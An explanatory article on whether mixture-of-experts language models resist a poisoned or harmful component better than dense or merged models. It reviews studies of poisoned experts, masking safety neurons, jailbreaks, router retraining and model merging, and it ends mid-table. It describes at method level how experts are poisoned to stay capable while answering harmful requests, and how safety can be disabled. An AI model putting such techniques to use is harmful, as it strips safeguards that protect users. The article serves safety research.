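# Mixture-of-experts and dense language models: safety when one component is harmful

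## Dense models, mixture-of-experts models and what counts as a harmful component

A dense language model uses all its parameters, the numerical weights set during training, to process every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that sends each token to a few of them, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Developers can therefore make an MoE model much larger without a matching rise in computation per token. Many large models with public weights now use this design, including Llama 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5.

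The mixture-of-experts design matters for safety because it divides a model into pieces that can go wrong individually. Someone may have poisoned one expert, trained it carelessly or switched it off, and the other experts might contain the damage. Safe behavior by the whole system doesn't show that every expert is safe, and safe experts don't guarantee a safe system. A model can refuse every harmful request in a test while containing an unsafe expert that the test never activated. It can also give harmful answers even though each of its source models was safe alone, if the router combines them in ways nobody trained for.

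### From the feed-forward block to the MoE layer

Dense and MoE language models are both usually transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A token enters a layer as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The attention part of the layer mixes in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the vector's original length. The layer adds the result to the vector that entered the block and passes the sum on. Most of a large model's parameters are in these blocks. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* that the blocks hold 90 per cent of the parameters in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

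An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward block with several blocks, E₁, E₂ and so on, plus a router. If h is the vector that reaches them, the output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), with g(h) = softmax(TopK(Wh)).

W is the router's own matrix, and Wh gives one score per expert. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are never negative and add up to one; an expert with a score of minus infinity gets a weight of zero, and the model need not run it at all. Here is one token in a layer with four experts and k = 2:

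| Expert | Router score | After TopK | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −∞ | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −∞ | 0 |

The output is 0.73 E₁(h) + 0.27 E₂(h). (Some descriptions have TopK set the rejected scores to zero, as Kim, Na and colleagues, in *MOEVIL*, a 2025 paper on poisoned experts, do. Taken literally that fails, because e⁰ is 1: experts 3 and 4 would each receive about 8 per cent of the weight and all four experts would run.)

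Expert 3 has no effect on this token at this layer, whatever the expert contains. This is why some people hope that sparse models can limit the damage from a harmful expert. Expert 2 is a harder case, because a weight of 0.27 does not mean that it has 27 per cent of the influence. Suppose vectors had only two entries, with E₁(h) = (1, 0) and E₂(h) = (0, 4). The output would be (0.73, 1.08), so Expert 2 would contribute the larger number despite its smaller weight. Dilution, the weakening of one expert's influence through mixing or non-selection, therefore depends on both what the experts compute and how the router weights them.

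The router in each layer also selects experts separately for each token. A 200-token answer from a model with 40 MoE layers therefore involves 8,000 routing decisions, and a harmful expert that receives none of the first few hundred tokens of a conversation may still receive the next one.

Cai and colleagues use "dense MoE" for an older design in which a router assigns a weight to every expert and all of them run. The term can mislead because an ordinary dense model has a single feed-forward block per layer and no router.

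### What every token still passes through

Experts are only partly separate because they share the rest of the model. The embeddings turn every token into a vector, which then passes through the attention parts of every layer and through every router. Some models also keep ordinary feed-forward blocks in a few layers.

The size of this common part can be calculated from published figures for Mixtral 8x7B, an early MoE model with eight experts per layer and top-2 routing. It has about 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. If c is the common part and e the parameters of one expert across all layers, then c + 8e = 47 and c + 2e = 13, which gives roughly 5.7 billion for e and 1.7 billion for c. The "8x7B" in the name therefore refers to eight sets of feed-forward blocks that share the common part, not eight complete models of seven billion parameters. Every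 token passes through the common part, so a fault there reaches every token.

Newer models activate a far smaller fraction of their parameters. Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5 per cent, are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a news report that draws on the developer's model card, four of the model's 128 experts work at each step, together with one shared expert. Mistral reports that the smaller Mistral Small 4 also has 128 experts with four active. Choosing four of 128 experts allows about 10.7 million combinations in a single layer, so no test could try them all.

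A shared expert processes every token, whatever the router chooses. Designers introduced shared experts to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that many routed experts don't each have to learn it. In the formula, a shared expert adds a term S(h) to the sum, which the router does not control. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists the DeepSeek models from V2 to V4, Kimi-K2, Llama 4, Qwen3.5 and one version of Gemma 4 among the models with shared experts. Meng and colleagues also searched four MoE models for neurons (single units inside a block) that are relevant to safe behaviour, and found them in shared experts at 0.63 to 0.89 times their density in routed experts. They see shared experts as an opportunity, because safety training placed there takes effect on every token even if an attacker controls the router. For the same reason, a shared expert is the worst place for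 a fault, since no routing decision can avoid it.

### Composed and jointly trained models

Developers of a jointly trained model train experts and routers together from the start, usually with a penalty for uneven use of the experts. In the version that Cai and colleagues describe, the penalty is the number of experts times the sum, over experts, of the share of tokens an expert receives multiplied by the average weight the router gives it. With four experts and perfectly even use, it equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1; if one expert receives every token and all the router's weight, it rises to 4. The penalty encourages a balanced load, but it doesn't encourage one expert per subject, such as chemistry or law. A jointly trained model's dangerous knowledge, or its tendency to refuse, may therefore not be located in any one place.

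A composed model is built from several fine-tuned models, perhaps made by different parties. The builder extracts their feed-forward blocks and installs them side by side as experts. In such a model, "the mathematics expert" has a definite meaning, because it refers to the blocks from one source model in all layers. Facebook's research group proposed a method like this called Branch-Train-Mix, and a tool called MergeKit automates the assembly. Attention parts and embeddings cannot be installed side by side in this way, so the builder must use one source model's copy or merge several into one set of weights.

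The builder then trains the routers, typically on data from the experts' own tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that routers trained on mathematics, code and similar material have had no training on harmful requests, so those requests could go to either a well-behaved expert or a bad one.

### How a component comes to be harmful

An MoE model built from existing models can include an unsafe expert. Kim and colleagues describe a scenario in which an adversary fine-tunes a model to do well at some task and also to answer harmful requests, then publishes it on an open platform. A company downloads it and combines it with safe models in an MoE model. The adversary has no access to the routers or the later training. An expert can also be unsafe without malice, since many public fine-tuned models started from base models that had no safety training and remain unsafe.

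Other faults arise when further training changes an assembled model that was previously acceptable. Meng and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes the whole model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Kim and colleagues note from earlier work that well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safety too. There may be no single bad expert to find afterwards, because the changes can spread across all experts, lie in the attention components, or consist of routing drift, in which familiar requests begin to reach different experts.

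A model can also become harmful by losing something. Pre-training may have left it with dangerous knowledge that it withholds only because certain parts produce refusals. Take those parts away and the knowledge comes out, although nobody added anything harmful. Meng and colleagues describe an attacker who records which neurons respond to harmful and to harmless text, and then masks the ones that matter for safety. They cite earlier attacks in which disabling 1 to 5 per cent of neurons was enough to collapse a model's safety. No training is necessary for this, and a company that compresses a model to save memory could do it by accident. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, may have a similar effect if it shifts tokens away from the relevant experts and leaves them intact but idle. (Loss can be useful as well: if the dangerous knowledge itself sat in one expert, removing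 that expert would make the model safer.)

These are separate problems because sparsity affects them differently. Averaging over several experts reduces the influence of any one of them, whether it is a harmful expert among safe ones or an expert that refuses among several that would comply.

### Harmfulness, refusal and attack success

In most safety experiments on these models, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and sort its answers. Kim and colleagues count an answer as safe if it appropriately rejects the request and as harmful if it offers helpful explanation or guidance.

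The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Mistral, for instance, claims that Mistral Large 4 declines 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, according to news.at, which adds that all the test figures come from the company itself. A model that declined every request would score 100 per cent without being useful, so careful studies also count refusals of harmless requests.

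The simplest harmfulness score is the percentage of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Some researchers instead grade each answer for severity and report the average, so two harmfulness scores may not be comparable. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer under a given attack, such as a jailbreak, harmful fine-tuning or the removal of neurons. A low rate against weak attacks is poor evidence that the model would resist strong ones.

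A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving useful instructions, so its refusal rate doesn't determine its harmfulness score. Suppose a damaged model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 60, gives useful instructions in 25 cases and produces nonsense in 15. Its refusal rate is 60 per cent and its harmfulness score is 25. Counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack would give a score of 40. The difference matters in MoE experiments because switching off experts can damage a model's fluency as well as its refusals.

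Because there are thousands of answers, researchers usually classify them with an automatic judge. The judge may be a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", or another language model that takes the request and the answer and returns a label or grade. Phrase searches miss refusals in unusual words and miscount answers that open with an apology and then comply. Model judges do better on such cases but also make errors. If a judge wrongly labels 5 per cent of safe answers as harmful, a model that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time will appear to do so about 6 per cent of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between a dense and a sparse model may therefore be due to the judge's errors.

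### Noisy inputs and bad components

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) argues theoretically that MoE models are more robust than dense ones to noise in their input features. This argument could easily be misapplied to harmful components. The paper compares the two kinds of model at equal total parameters in a simplified linear setting. The input features fall into blocks, each block belongs to one expert, and random noise with variance σ² disturbs every feature. The dense estimator must use all the blocks, while the sparse one uses only the block that matters, assuming the router picks it correctly.

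In the simplest case, with one feature per block, a signal of variance 1, noise of variance σ² and a true coefficient β, the best sparse estimate is β/(1 + σ²). The best dense estimate is pβ/(p + σ²), where p is the share of inputs that belong to the block. With four equally common blocks and σ² = 0.5, the sparse model recovers two thirds of the true coefficient and the dense model one third. The dense estimate is smaller because each feature contains noise on every input but signal on only a quarter of them. Without noise, both estimates equal β. Sun and colleagues also report better robustness to noise in experiments with small non-linear networks and with classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations.

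None of this concerns a compromised expert. The theory assumes that the noise is random, averages out to zero and affects only the inputs, and that the experts have learned correctly from their data. A poisoned expert's errors come from its weights and go in the same direction each time, perhaps only on the requests that matter. Correct routing, which the theory also assumes, can even make the problem worse. If the compromised expert is the one best suited to a token, a perfect router will send the token to it, and the filter that kept out noise from the other blocks will also keep out the safe experts that might have corrected the answer.

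### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Testing whether sparse design protects a model requires a dense model for comparison, and choosing one is hard. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty when comparing ordinary performance in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. Many earlier comparisons matched the training data or the training compute but let the other quantities vary. Li and colleagues matched total parameters, compute and data together, and trained nearly 200 models of about two billion parameters and over 50 of about seven billion. The best MoE models, which activated around 20 per cent of their parameters, outperformed dense ones.

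Their method raises a complication that also applies to safety experiments. A model that activates a fifth of its parameters uses roughly a fifth of the compute on each token, so with the same total compute it can train on up to about five times as many tokens. Li and colleagues repeated their existing data so that they didn't need more. In a safety experiment, either adding new data or repeating old data changes how often the model trains on harmful text, for reasons unrelated to routing.

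The choice of parameter count also matters, since a model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters could be compared with a dense model of either size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers a little evidence on which is the better match. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property, here whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. On Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the probe's error was 0.044. The trend for dense models of the same family gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. A straight line between those points on logarithmic scales puts the equivalent dense model at about 13 billion parameters. This is an appendix result about truth probes, and refusal may scale differently, but it suggests that neither count is the natural match and that a careful study would include a dense model of each size.

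Alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, should use the same examples and method for the dense and MoE models, and the two should refuse about equally often before anyone tampers with them. Otherwise the comparison measures differences in safety training. The choice of which parameters to train also matters, since an MoE developer can update only the routers, only the experts or the whole model.

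The harmful intervention is the hardest thing to equalise between MoE and dense models. If an experimenter poisons one expert in four, the dense counterpart could be a model trained on the same harmful examples, a model with the same number of altered parameters, or an average of four dense models of which one is harmful. Training the whole dense model on the harmful data would give the attacker far more control than the owner of one expert has, and that difference alone would make the MoE model look robust. Applying an attack designed for dense models unchanged to an MoE model can also make the MoE model look more robust than it is, so the attacker should be free to adapt to each architecture within the same limits on data, compute and access.

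## One poisoned expert among four

A company that assembles an MoE model from downloaded experts may include a poisoned expert without knowing it. Kim and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and Samsung Research, tested this risk by building models from four experts, poisoning only the mathematics expert, and counting how many harmful requests each whole model then answered.

The four experts in each composed model came from one small base model, either Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both of which already refuse most harmful requests. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four subjects (mathematics, programming, commonsense reasoning and biomedical questions), using 100,000 examples per copy. They combined the four copies into one model with top-2 routing. The Llama version has 9.6 billion parameters, of which 5.3 billion are active for each token.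 They froze the expert blocks and trained the routers on 1,000 examples from each subject and 1,000 general instructions. Freezing the experts means that assembling the model takes little compute, but also that the company's own training never overwrites the poison.

Kim and colleagues measured harmfulness with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or harmful, and the score is the percentage labelled harmful.

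Kim and colleagues poisoned the mathematics expert in two ordinary ways, using the same 4,948 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful and a safe answer. Harmful supervised fine-tuning trains the expert to reproduce the harmful answers. Harmful preference training uses both answers and makes the harmful one more probable relative to the safe one. They mixed in 10,000 mathematics examples so that the expert kept its skill. The poisoned Llama expert scored 79.9 per cent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 80.8 for the clean one, so a company that checked only its mathematics would not have noticed the poisoning.

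| Training of the mathematics expert | Llama expert alone | Whole Llama model | Qwen expert alone | Whole Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 2.50 |
| Harmful preference training | 96.73 | 0.77 | 98.46 | 6.15 |
| Harmful supervised fine-tuning | 96.15 | 51.92 | 98.08 | 35.19 |

After harmful preference training, the Llama expert alone gave harmful answers to 503 of the 520 requests. The composed model containing it gave four harmful answers, and the same model with a clean mathematics expert gave three. Kim and colleagues conclude that sparse activation contributes to the model's robustness, and say that earlier poisoning methods fail because of "the robust nature of the MoE architecture".

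The paper's results for supervised fine-tuning don't support such a broad claim. With that method, the simpler of the two, the composed Llama model still gave 270 harmful answers. The attack became less effective, with the rate of harmful answers falling from 96 to 52 per cent, but no company would call a model safe if it complied with half of all harmful requests.

The two poisoned Llama experts were almost equally harmful alone, at 503 and 500 harmful answers, yet the models built from them differed by 266. An expert's harmfulness score on its own therefore says little about how much harm it will do in a mixture. (Testing the expert alone on harmful requests would still have exposed either of them.)

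### How mixing weakens a harmful expert

An invented example shows how dilution can produce such different results. Suppose a model is about to write the first word of its answer to a harmful request, and only "Sure" and "Sorry" are possible. Let d be the model's score for "Sure" minus its score for "Sorry", so that the probability of "Sure" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). With all the weight, the poisoned expert would make d equal to +12 and the safe expert would make it −8. If the router gives the poisoned expert weight w and the safe expert the rest, then

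d = 12w − 8(1 − w) = 20w − 8.

| Weight of the poisoned expert | d | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.35 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.45 | +1 | 73% |
| 1.00 | +12 | over 99.99% |

A model that always writes the more likely word will refuse at a weight of 0.35 and comply at 0.45. Changing the difference between the two router scores by about 0.4 moves the weight that far. The first word matters a lot because a model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

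A different poisoned expert might make d equal to +6 instead of +12. Alone, it would still write "Sure" 99.8 per cent of the time, so testing it alone would show that "Sure" wins but would hardly distinguish its margin from the first expert's. At equal weights, however, the mixture containing the first expert has d = +2 and writes "Sure" 88 per cent of the time, while the mixture containing the second has d = −1 and writes it 27 per cent of the time.

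This may partly explain why the two poisoning methods gave such different results. Kim and colleagues suggest another reason, that the routers gave the safe experts, especially the code expert, more weight than the preference-trained mathematics expert. Both explanations could be true. In a real model, the experts' contributions pass through many layers and non-linear steps, so they don't simply add up as they do here.

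The example also suggests that a model with a low harmfulness score could still be easier to jailbreak. If both active experts were safe, d would be −8, but with the poisoned expert at a weight of 0.25 it is −3. Both models refuse nearly always, but a jailbreak that raised d by 4 would make the poisoned model comply while the clean one still refused. AdvBench consists of plain requests, and Kim and colleagues did not try jailbreaks on the composed models, so it's unknown whether the model that scored 0.77 was as hard to manipulate as the clean one.

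### How often a token meets the poisoned expert

In a model with four experts, sparse routing is unlikely to keep a token away from the poisoned expert entirely. If the router used all experts equally and chose independently in each layer, the safe experts would outweigh the poisoned one, but top-2 routing would still activate it in half of the layers on average, or 14 of the 28 in the Llama model. The chance that a token avoided it in every layer would be (½)²⁸, about one in 270 million.

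Much sparser models don't exclude the bad expert either. Suppose a model has 48 layers and activates 8 of 128 experts in each, where an expert is the set of blocks from one source model. The bad expert is active in a given layer with probability 8/128, or 1/16, and inactive in all 48 with probability (15/16)⁴⁸, about 0.045. It would therefore be active somewhere for about 95 per cent of tokens, typically in three layers. Even if only one block in one layer were bad, nearly every 200-token answer would use it at least once.

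The larger pool reduces the bad expert's influence. Under even routing, an expert's average share of the weight is one divided by the number of experts, so it falls from 1/4 to 1/128. The number of active experts doesn't affect this average. With four experts, the poisoned one averages a quarter of the weight whether the router runs all four at equal weight, two at half weight each, or one chosen at random.

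Activating fewer experts makes the poisoned expert's share vary more from token to token. Averaged over 28 layers, that share would typically differ from a quarter by about 8 percentage points if one expert ran per layer, by about 5 if two ran, and not at all if all four ran and contributed equally. When the answer depends on whether the share crosses a threshold, greater variation causes more accidental crossings.

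In practice, routers choose experts based on a token's content, so they don't use them all equally. Neighbouring layers also receive similar vectors, so their choices aren't independent. The poisoned expert's share could be far above a quarter if harmful requests resemble the material it usually handles, or far below if they resemble another expert's. The experiments with other routers and other sets of experts show how much routing matters.

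### Changing the router

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other routers. The first was the same top-2 router trained without the penalty for using experts unevenly. The second sampled a single expert for each token in each layer, with nearly equal chances. The third ran all four experts and took a weighted sum of their outputs, so it wasn't sparse. The table shows the harmfulness of the whole model.

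| Router | Llama, preference training | Llama, supervised fine-tuning | Qwen, preference training | Qwen, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 0.77 | 51.92 | 6.15 | 35.19 |
| Top-2, no balance penalty | 21.92 | 38.27 | 17.50 | 44.04 |
| One sampled expert | 25.96 | 3.46 | 35.58 | 6.73 |
| All four experts | 13.85 | 17.12 | 18.85 | 27.31 |

The score of 0.77 is the lowest in the table. With every other router, the same poisoned Llama expert produced harmful answers to 14 to 26 per cent of requests. In both model families, sampling one expert made preference training more effective and supervised fine-tuning much less effective. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement in preference training to the poisoned expert being more likely to be selected. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same change weakened supervised fine-tuning.

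A company doesn't know which method an attacker has used, so the higher of the two scores for each router is more useful. For Llama, these scores are 51.92 with top-2 routing, 38.27 without the penalty, 25.96 with one sampled expert and 17.12 with all four. For Qwen, they are 35.19, 44.04, 35.58 and 27.31. In both families, the router that ran every expert had the lowest worst-case score. This fits better with the idea that mixing experts provides the protection than with the claim that sparse activation does. Running all four experts takes more computation, because all 9.6 billion parameters of the Llama model are then active for every token.

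### Changing the other experts

The number of safe experts also affected the score. With the poisoned mathematics expert alone, harmful preference training gave a score of 96.73. Adding the safe code expert reduced it to 19.62, then adding the reasoning expert reduced it to 3.46 and the biomedical expert to 0.77. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that more safe experts dilute the harm.

The first of those steps is the largest, and sparsity can't account for it, because with top-2 routing and only two experts, both process every token. The score for one expert comes from the complete poisoned model, whereas a composed model uses only that model's feed-forward blocks. If the poisoning also changed the attention layers, leaving those out could also have removed some of the harm. A control with the composed model's attention layers and only the poisoned expert's blocks would separate that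 loss from dilution, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

Which experts are present can matter more than how many. Kim and colleagues also built Llama models with three experts, leaving out a different safe one each time:

| Safe experts beside the poisoned one | Preference training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, reasoning, biomedical | 0.77 | 51.92 |
| Code, reasoning | 3.46 | 52.50 |
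| Code, biomedical | 1.15 | 63.85 |
| Reasoning, biomedical | 58.46 | 3.65 |

Removing the code expert reverses the ranking of the two poisoning methods. Preference training, which had almost no effect on the safety of the four-expert model, now leads to harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Each three-expert model has two safe experts and one poisoned one, and uses two of them for each token, so neither the sparsity nor the number of safe experts can explain the difference between the last row and the two above it.

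In further tests, Kim and colleagues used harmful supervised fine-tuning to poison a different expert. The whole Llama model scored 51.92 when they poisoned the mathematics expert and 42.88 when they poisoned the code expert, but only 13.46 for the reasoning expert and 5.77 for the biomedical one. The reasoning and biomedical experts had trained on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, while the mathematics and code experts had trained on worked explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because the routers seldom send an explanatory answer to an expert that has only produced letters.

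The same idea could explain the results for preference training. In every model where that method failed, at least one safe expert had been trained on explanations and could compete with the poisoned one for the tokens of a long answer. In the model without the code expert, only the poisoned expert had been trained on explanations. This is an inference from a handful of models, and it doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning became almost harmless without the code expert. The scores also include no measure of variation between repeated training runs, so some of the irregularity could be chance.

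A company cannot tell from ordinary performance tests which combinations of experts are more harmful. The three-expert model without the code expert scored 95.59 for overall capability under preference training and 95.96 under supervised fine-tuning, where 100 means that the composed model matches each clean specialist in its own subject. Yet the harmfulness of those two models differed by a factor of 16.

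### A safe expert as a defence

The poisoning methods described so far were designed for single models. Kim and colleagues found that poisoning designed for composed models raised system-level harmfulness to 79.42 for Llama and 64.04 for Qwen with top-2 routing. Adding two safe experts to the Llama model, for six experts in total, reduced its score only to 54.62.

They then tried a deliberate defence, training the code expert so that the composed model would route harmful requests to it and it would answer them safely. Against harmful supervised fine-tuning, this reduced the Llama model's score from 51.92 to 0.58, the same as with no poisoning. Against the purpose-built poisoning, it reduced the score from 79.42 to 29.81, so the model still complied with almost a third of the requests. Overall capability changed by less than one point.

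Kim and colleagues gave the defender two advantages that a company with no specific suspicions would lack. The defender knew how the attack worked, and the defensive expert trained on the same harmful requests as the poisoned one, with the preferred answers reversed. But the defensive expert takes few resources and, unlike a filter, doesn't require anyone to know which of the other experts is bad.

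### Training the routers or the experts

A company can also give the finished model safety training. Kim and colleagues did this with preference training that rewarded safe answers over harmful ones, at first updating only the routers. This worked well when one of the four experts was poisoned but was largely ineffective when two or more were. Kim and colleagues point out that training only the routers can change how much weight the harmful blocks receive but can't alter the blocks themselves.

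They then also trained the expert blocks in the four layers that mattered most to their attack. This reduced harmfulness significantly even with two or three poisoned experts, but it multiplied the number of trainable parameters by 3,512. The ratio can be reconstructed from the dimensions of the Llama model. Its vectors have 3,072 entries, so a router for four experts has 3,072 × 4 weights, and all 28 routers together have about 344,000. One expert's block in one layer has about 75.5 million parameters, so sixteen blocks (four experts in four layers) have about 1.2 billion.

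The multiple is so large mainly because routers are tiny. Those 1.2 billion parameters are an eighth of the model, whereas ordinary safety training of a dense model often updates every parameter. The comparison shows only that training the routers alone was inadequate, not that there is a fundamental trade-off between safety and efficiency, as Kim and colleagues claim. Their larger update also relied on knowing which four layers to unfreeze, so a company without that knowledge might have to train many more layers.

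In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) made composed models mostly safe by training only the routers, even though every expert was unsafe. This result seems to contradict the failure of router training. Their experts were low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen base model's weights. They trained each of 18 adapters on harmful answers from one category, such as cybercrime or privacy violation. They then trained the routers, which chose two adapters per layer for each token, on 800 safe and informative answers written by GPT-4.

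On AdvBench, the share of safe answers rose from 11.9 per cent for the base model, Mistral-7B, to 97.2 per cent for the composed model. With the smaller Qwen-3B, it rose from 31.1 to 73.2 per cent. Routers can therefore sometimes produce safe answers from unsafe parts. Choosing experts for each token appears to be essential. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues used one adapter for the whole answer, the model became unsafe again, but when they chose one for each token, 84 per cent of answers remained safe.

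Several differences could explain why router training succeeded here and failed for Kim and colleagues, though no experiment has varied them one at a time. Hashemzadeh and colleagues had more experts to combine, and their adapters only corrected a base model that still processed every token. Their routers learned directly from examples of good answers to harmful requests. Their experts were not designed to resist safety training or to work inside a mixture, whereas Kim and colleagues built their poisoned experts for that setting.

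Hashemzadeh and colleagues also compared the sparse model with dense adapters, but differences in training make the result less decisive than it looks. They trained single adapters on the harmful and safe data together, matching one to the sparse model's computation per token and another to the capacity of all 18 adapters. Only 9.5 and 9.2 per cent of these models' answers were safe. But the data contained over 10,000 harmful examples per category and only 800 safe examples in total, so the dense adapters learned almost entirely from harmful text. The sparse model's routers trained on the safe examples separately, after the harmful training had finished. A fairer comparison would have trained the dense adapters in the same two stages.

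In another test, they fine-tuned the original dense Mistral-7B on the same 800 safe answers. Between 12 and 20 per cent of its answers were then safe in the four categories those examples covered, compared with 74 to 94 per cent for the composed model with four unsafe adapters. This comparison comes a little closer to isolating the effect of routing but still doesn't do so, because the dense model had not first trained on the harmful data.

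None of this makes the experts safe. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful knowledge remains intact in the adapters and that someone with access to the weights could bypass the router or merge an unsafe adapter into the base model. Their method protects a model behind an interface much better than one whose weights are public. (Whether safety training leaves unsafe experts behind in jointly trained models is a separate problem.)

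### The missing dense model and the search for a replication

Kim and colleagues did not test a dense counterpart to their composed model, so their experiment can't show that sparse design is safer. The poisoned expert alone is a poor substitute because the attacker controlled all of its final training. An average of the four source models' weights would have been a fairer baseline and would have tested whether routing adds anything beyond simple averaging.

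The experiment's small scale also limits how far its results apply. Four experts of three billion parameters each are realistic for a hobbyist's composed model, but a commercial model with 128 experts per layer is very different. If routing were even, one bad expert among 128 would have much less weight than one among four. But routing on harmful requests might be far from even, and nobody knows whether safe experts would compete for those tokens as the code expert apparently did.

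Relying on one judge is a smaller problem for the main result. Hashemzadeh and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with their own judge, GPT-4o, on 500 answers from five models, and the two judges agreed on whether an answer was safe 84.1 per cent of the time. Disagreement on that scale could easily change the order of routers that scored 14 and 17, but it is very unlikely to account for the difference between four harmful answers and 270.

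No one appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment as of October 2026. First author Jaehan Kim's publication page lists a 2026 follow-up from the same group, but it concerns safe fine-tuning of MoE models and doesn't repeat the poisoned-expert test.

The nearest independent evidence comes from *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which studied groups of complete models instead of experts inside one model. The researchers took five Qwen models of seven billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a different domain, and added a malicious sixth. In some of their systems, a router sent each request to a single model. In another, the system chose each word by averaging all the models' scores for the possible next words.

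Performance fell most when each request went to a single model, an extreme form of sparse selection. With one of the routers, average performance over ten tests fell by as much as 35 per cent. On CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, that router's score fell from 0.613 to between 0.168 and 0.302, depending on how Yang and colleagues had made the sixth model malicious. Averaging the models' next-word scores showed no overall loss, which they attribute to the small weight of each model. However, the CocoNot score for averaging still fell from 0.499 to 0.483 with one kind of malicious model and to 0.454 with another.

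These systems differ from an MoE model because their routers choose once per request and never mix the malicious model's output with anything else. Their results separate the effects of selection and averaging, which top-2 routing combines. Selection offered little protection when the router picked the wrong model, while averaging limited what one bad model could do. That protection also depends on bad models being rare. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of malicious models to five, in tests of one router and a system in which models debate their answers, performance on CocoNot fell by 88 per cent.

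## One unsafe model merged into shared weights

A developer can average the weights of several fine-tuned models into one dense model instead of keeping the models separate and routing tokens between them. This technique, called model merging, needs no further training. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports that public model hubs now host tens of thousands of merged models. Merging one unsafe model with several safe ones is the closest dense counterpart to building an MoE model with one poisoned expert. In both cases, whoever supplied the unsafe component controls only that component.

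### A quarter of the change on every token

The source models must have the same architecture, and they usually start from the same base model. For each source, the builder subtracts the base model's weights from the source's weights. The difference, or task vector, contains everything that fine-tuning changed. The merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_base + Σᵢ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ_base),

where θᵢ stands for the weights of source model i and λᵢ sets how strongly that model counts. With four models and every λ equal to ¼, the result is the plain average of the four.

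Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 in three safe models, and 0.58 in an unsafe one. The merged weight is 0.50 + ¼(0.02 − 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.08) = 0.525. The unsafe model's change of 0.08 contributes a quarter of its size, 0.02. The same averaging applies to every weight, so every layer processes every token with a quarter of the unsafe model's changes. A router would instead give the unsafe model more influence on some tokens and less on others. Nobody can switch off the unsafe model's contribution while the merged model runs, because only the combined value, 0.525, is stored.

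When one unsafe model's weights are averaged with those of three safe models, the merged model keeps a quarter of the unsafe model's weight changes, but not necessarily a quarter of their effect. Suppose two weights multiply a signal of 1 in turn, and both weights are 1 in the base and the three safe models. If both are 3 in the unsafe model, its output is 9, an increase of 8. The merged weights are then 1.5 and the output is 2.25, an increase of 1.25, which is only 16 per cent of the unsafe model's increase. If both weights are instead 0 in the unsafe model, its output falls to 0. The merged weights are then 0.75 and the output falls to 0.56, which is 44 per cent of the unsafe model's loss. Averaging the four models' outputs, as an MoE layer with equal routing weights does, would give 25 per cent in both cases. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example suggests that merging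 could preserve less than a quarter of an added behaviour and more than a quarter of the loss of an existing one.

### The experiment of 2024

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) measured the safety of merged language models in the conference paper *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, and believed they were the first to do so. They used two general models with safety training, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three specialists: OpenBioLLM for biomedicine, MAmmoTH2 for science and engineering, and WizardMath for mathematics. The specialists were ordinary public models that were less safe but had not been deliberately poisoned.

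Hammoud and colleagues sent each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers, and each model's score is the percentage labelled safe.

The experiments used several merging methods. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where the models disagree about whether to raise or lower a weight, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE-TIES first drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. SLERP moves along an arc between two models instead of a straight line. The builder has to choose the λ values, by trying a grid of settings or by running an evolutionary search, which tests many random settings and then samples new ones near the best. Another method, LM-Cocktail, sets them from each model's performance on sample questions.

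| | Llama + OpenBioLLM | Mistral + MAmmoTH2 | Mistral + MAmmoTH2 + WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|
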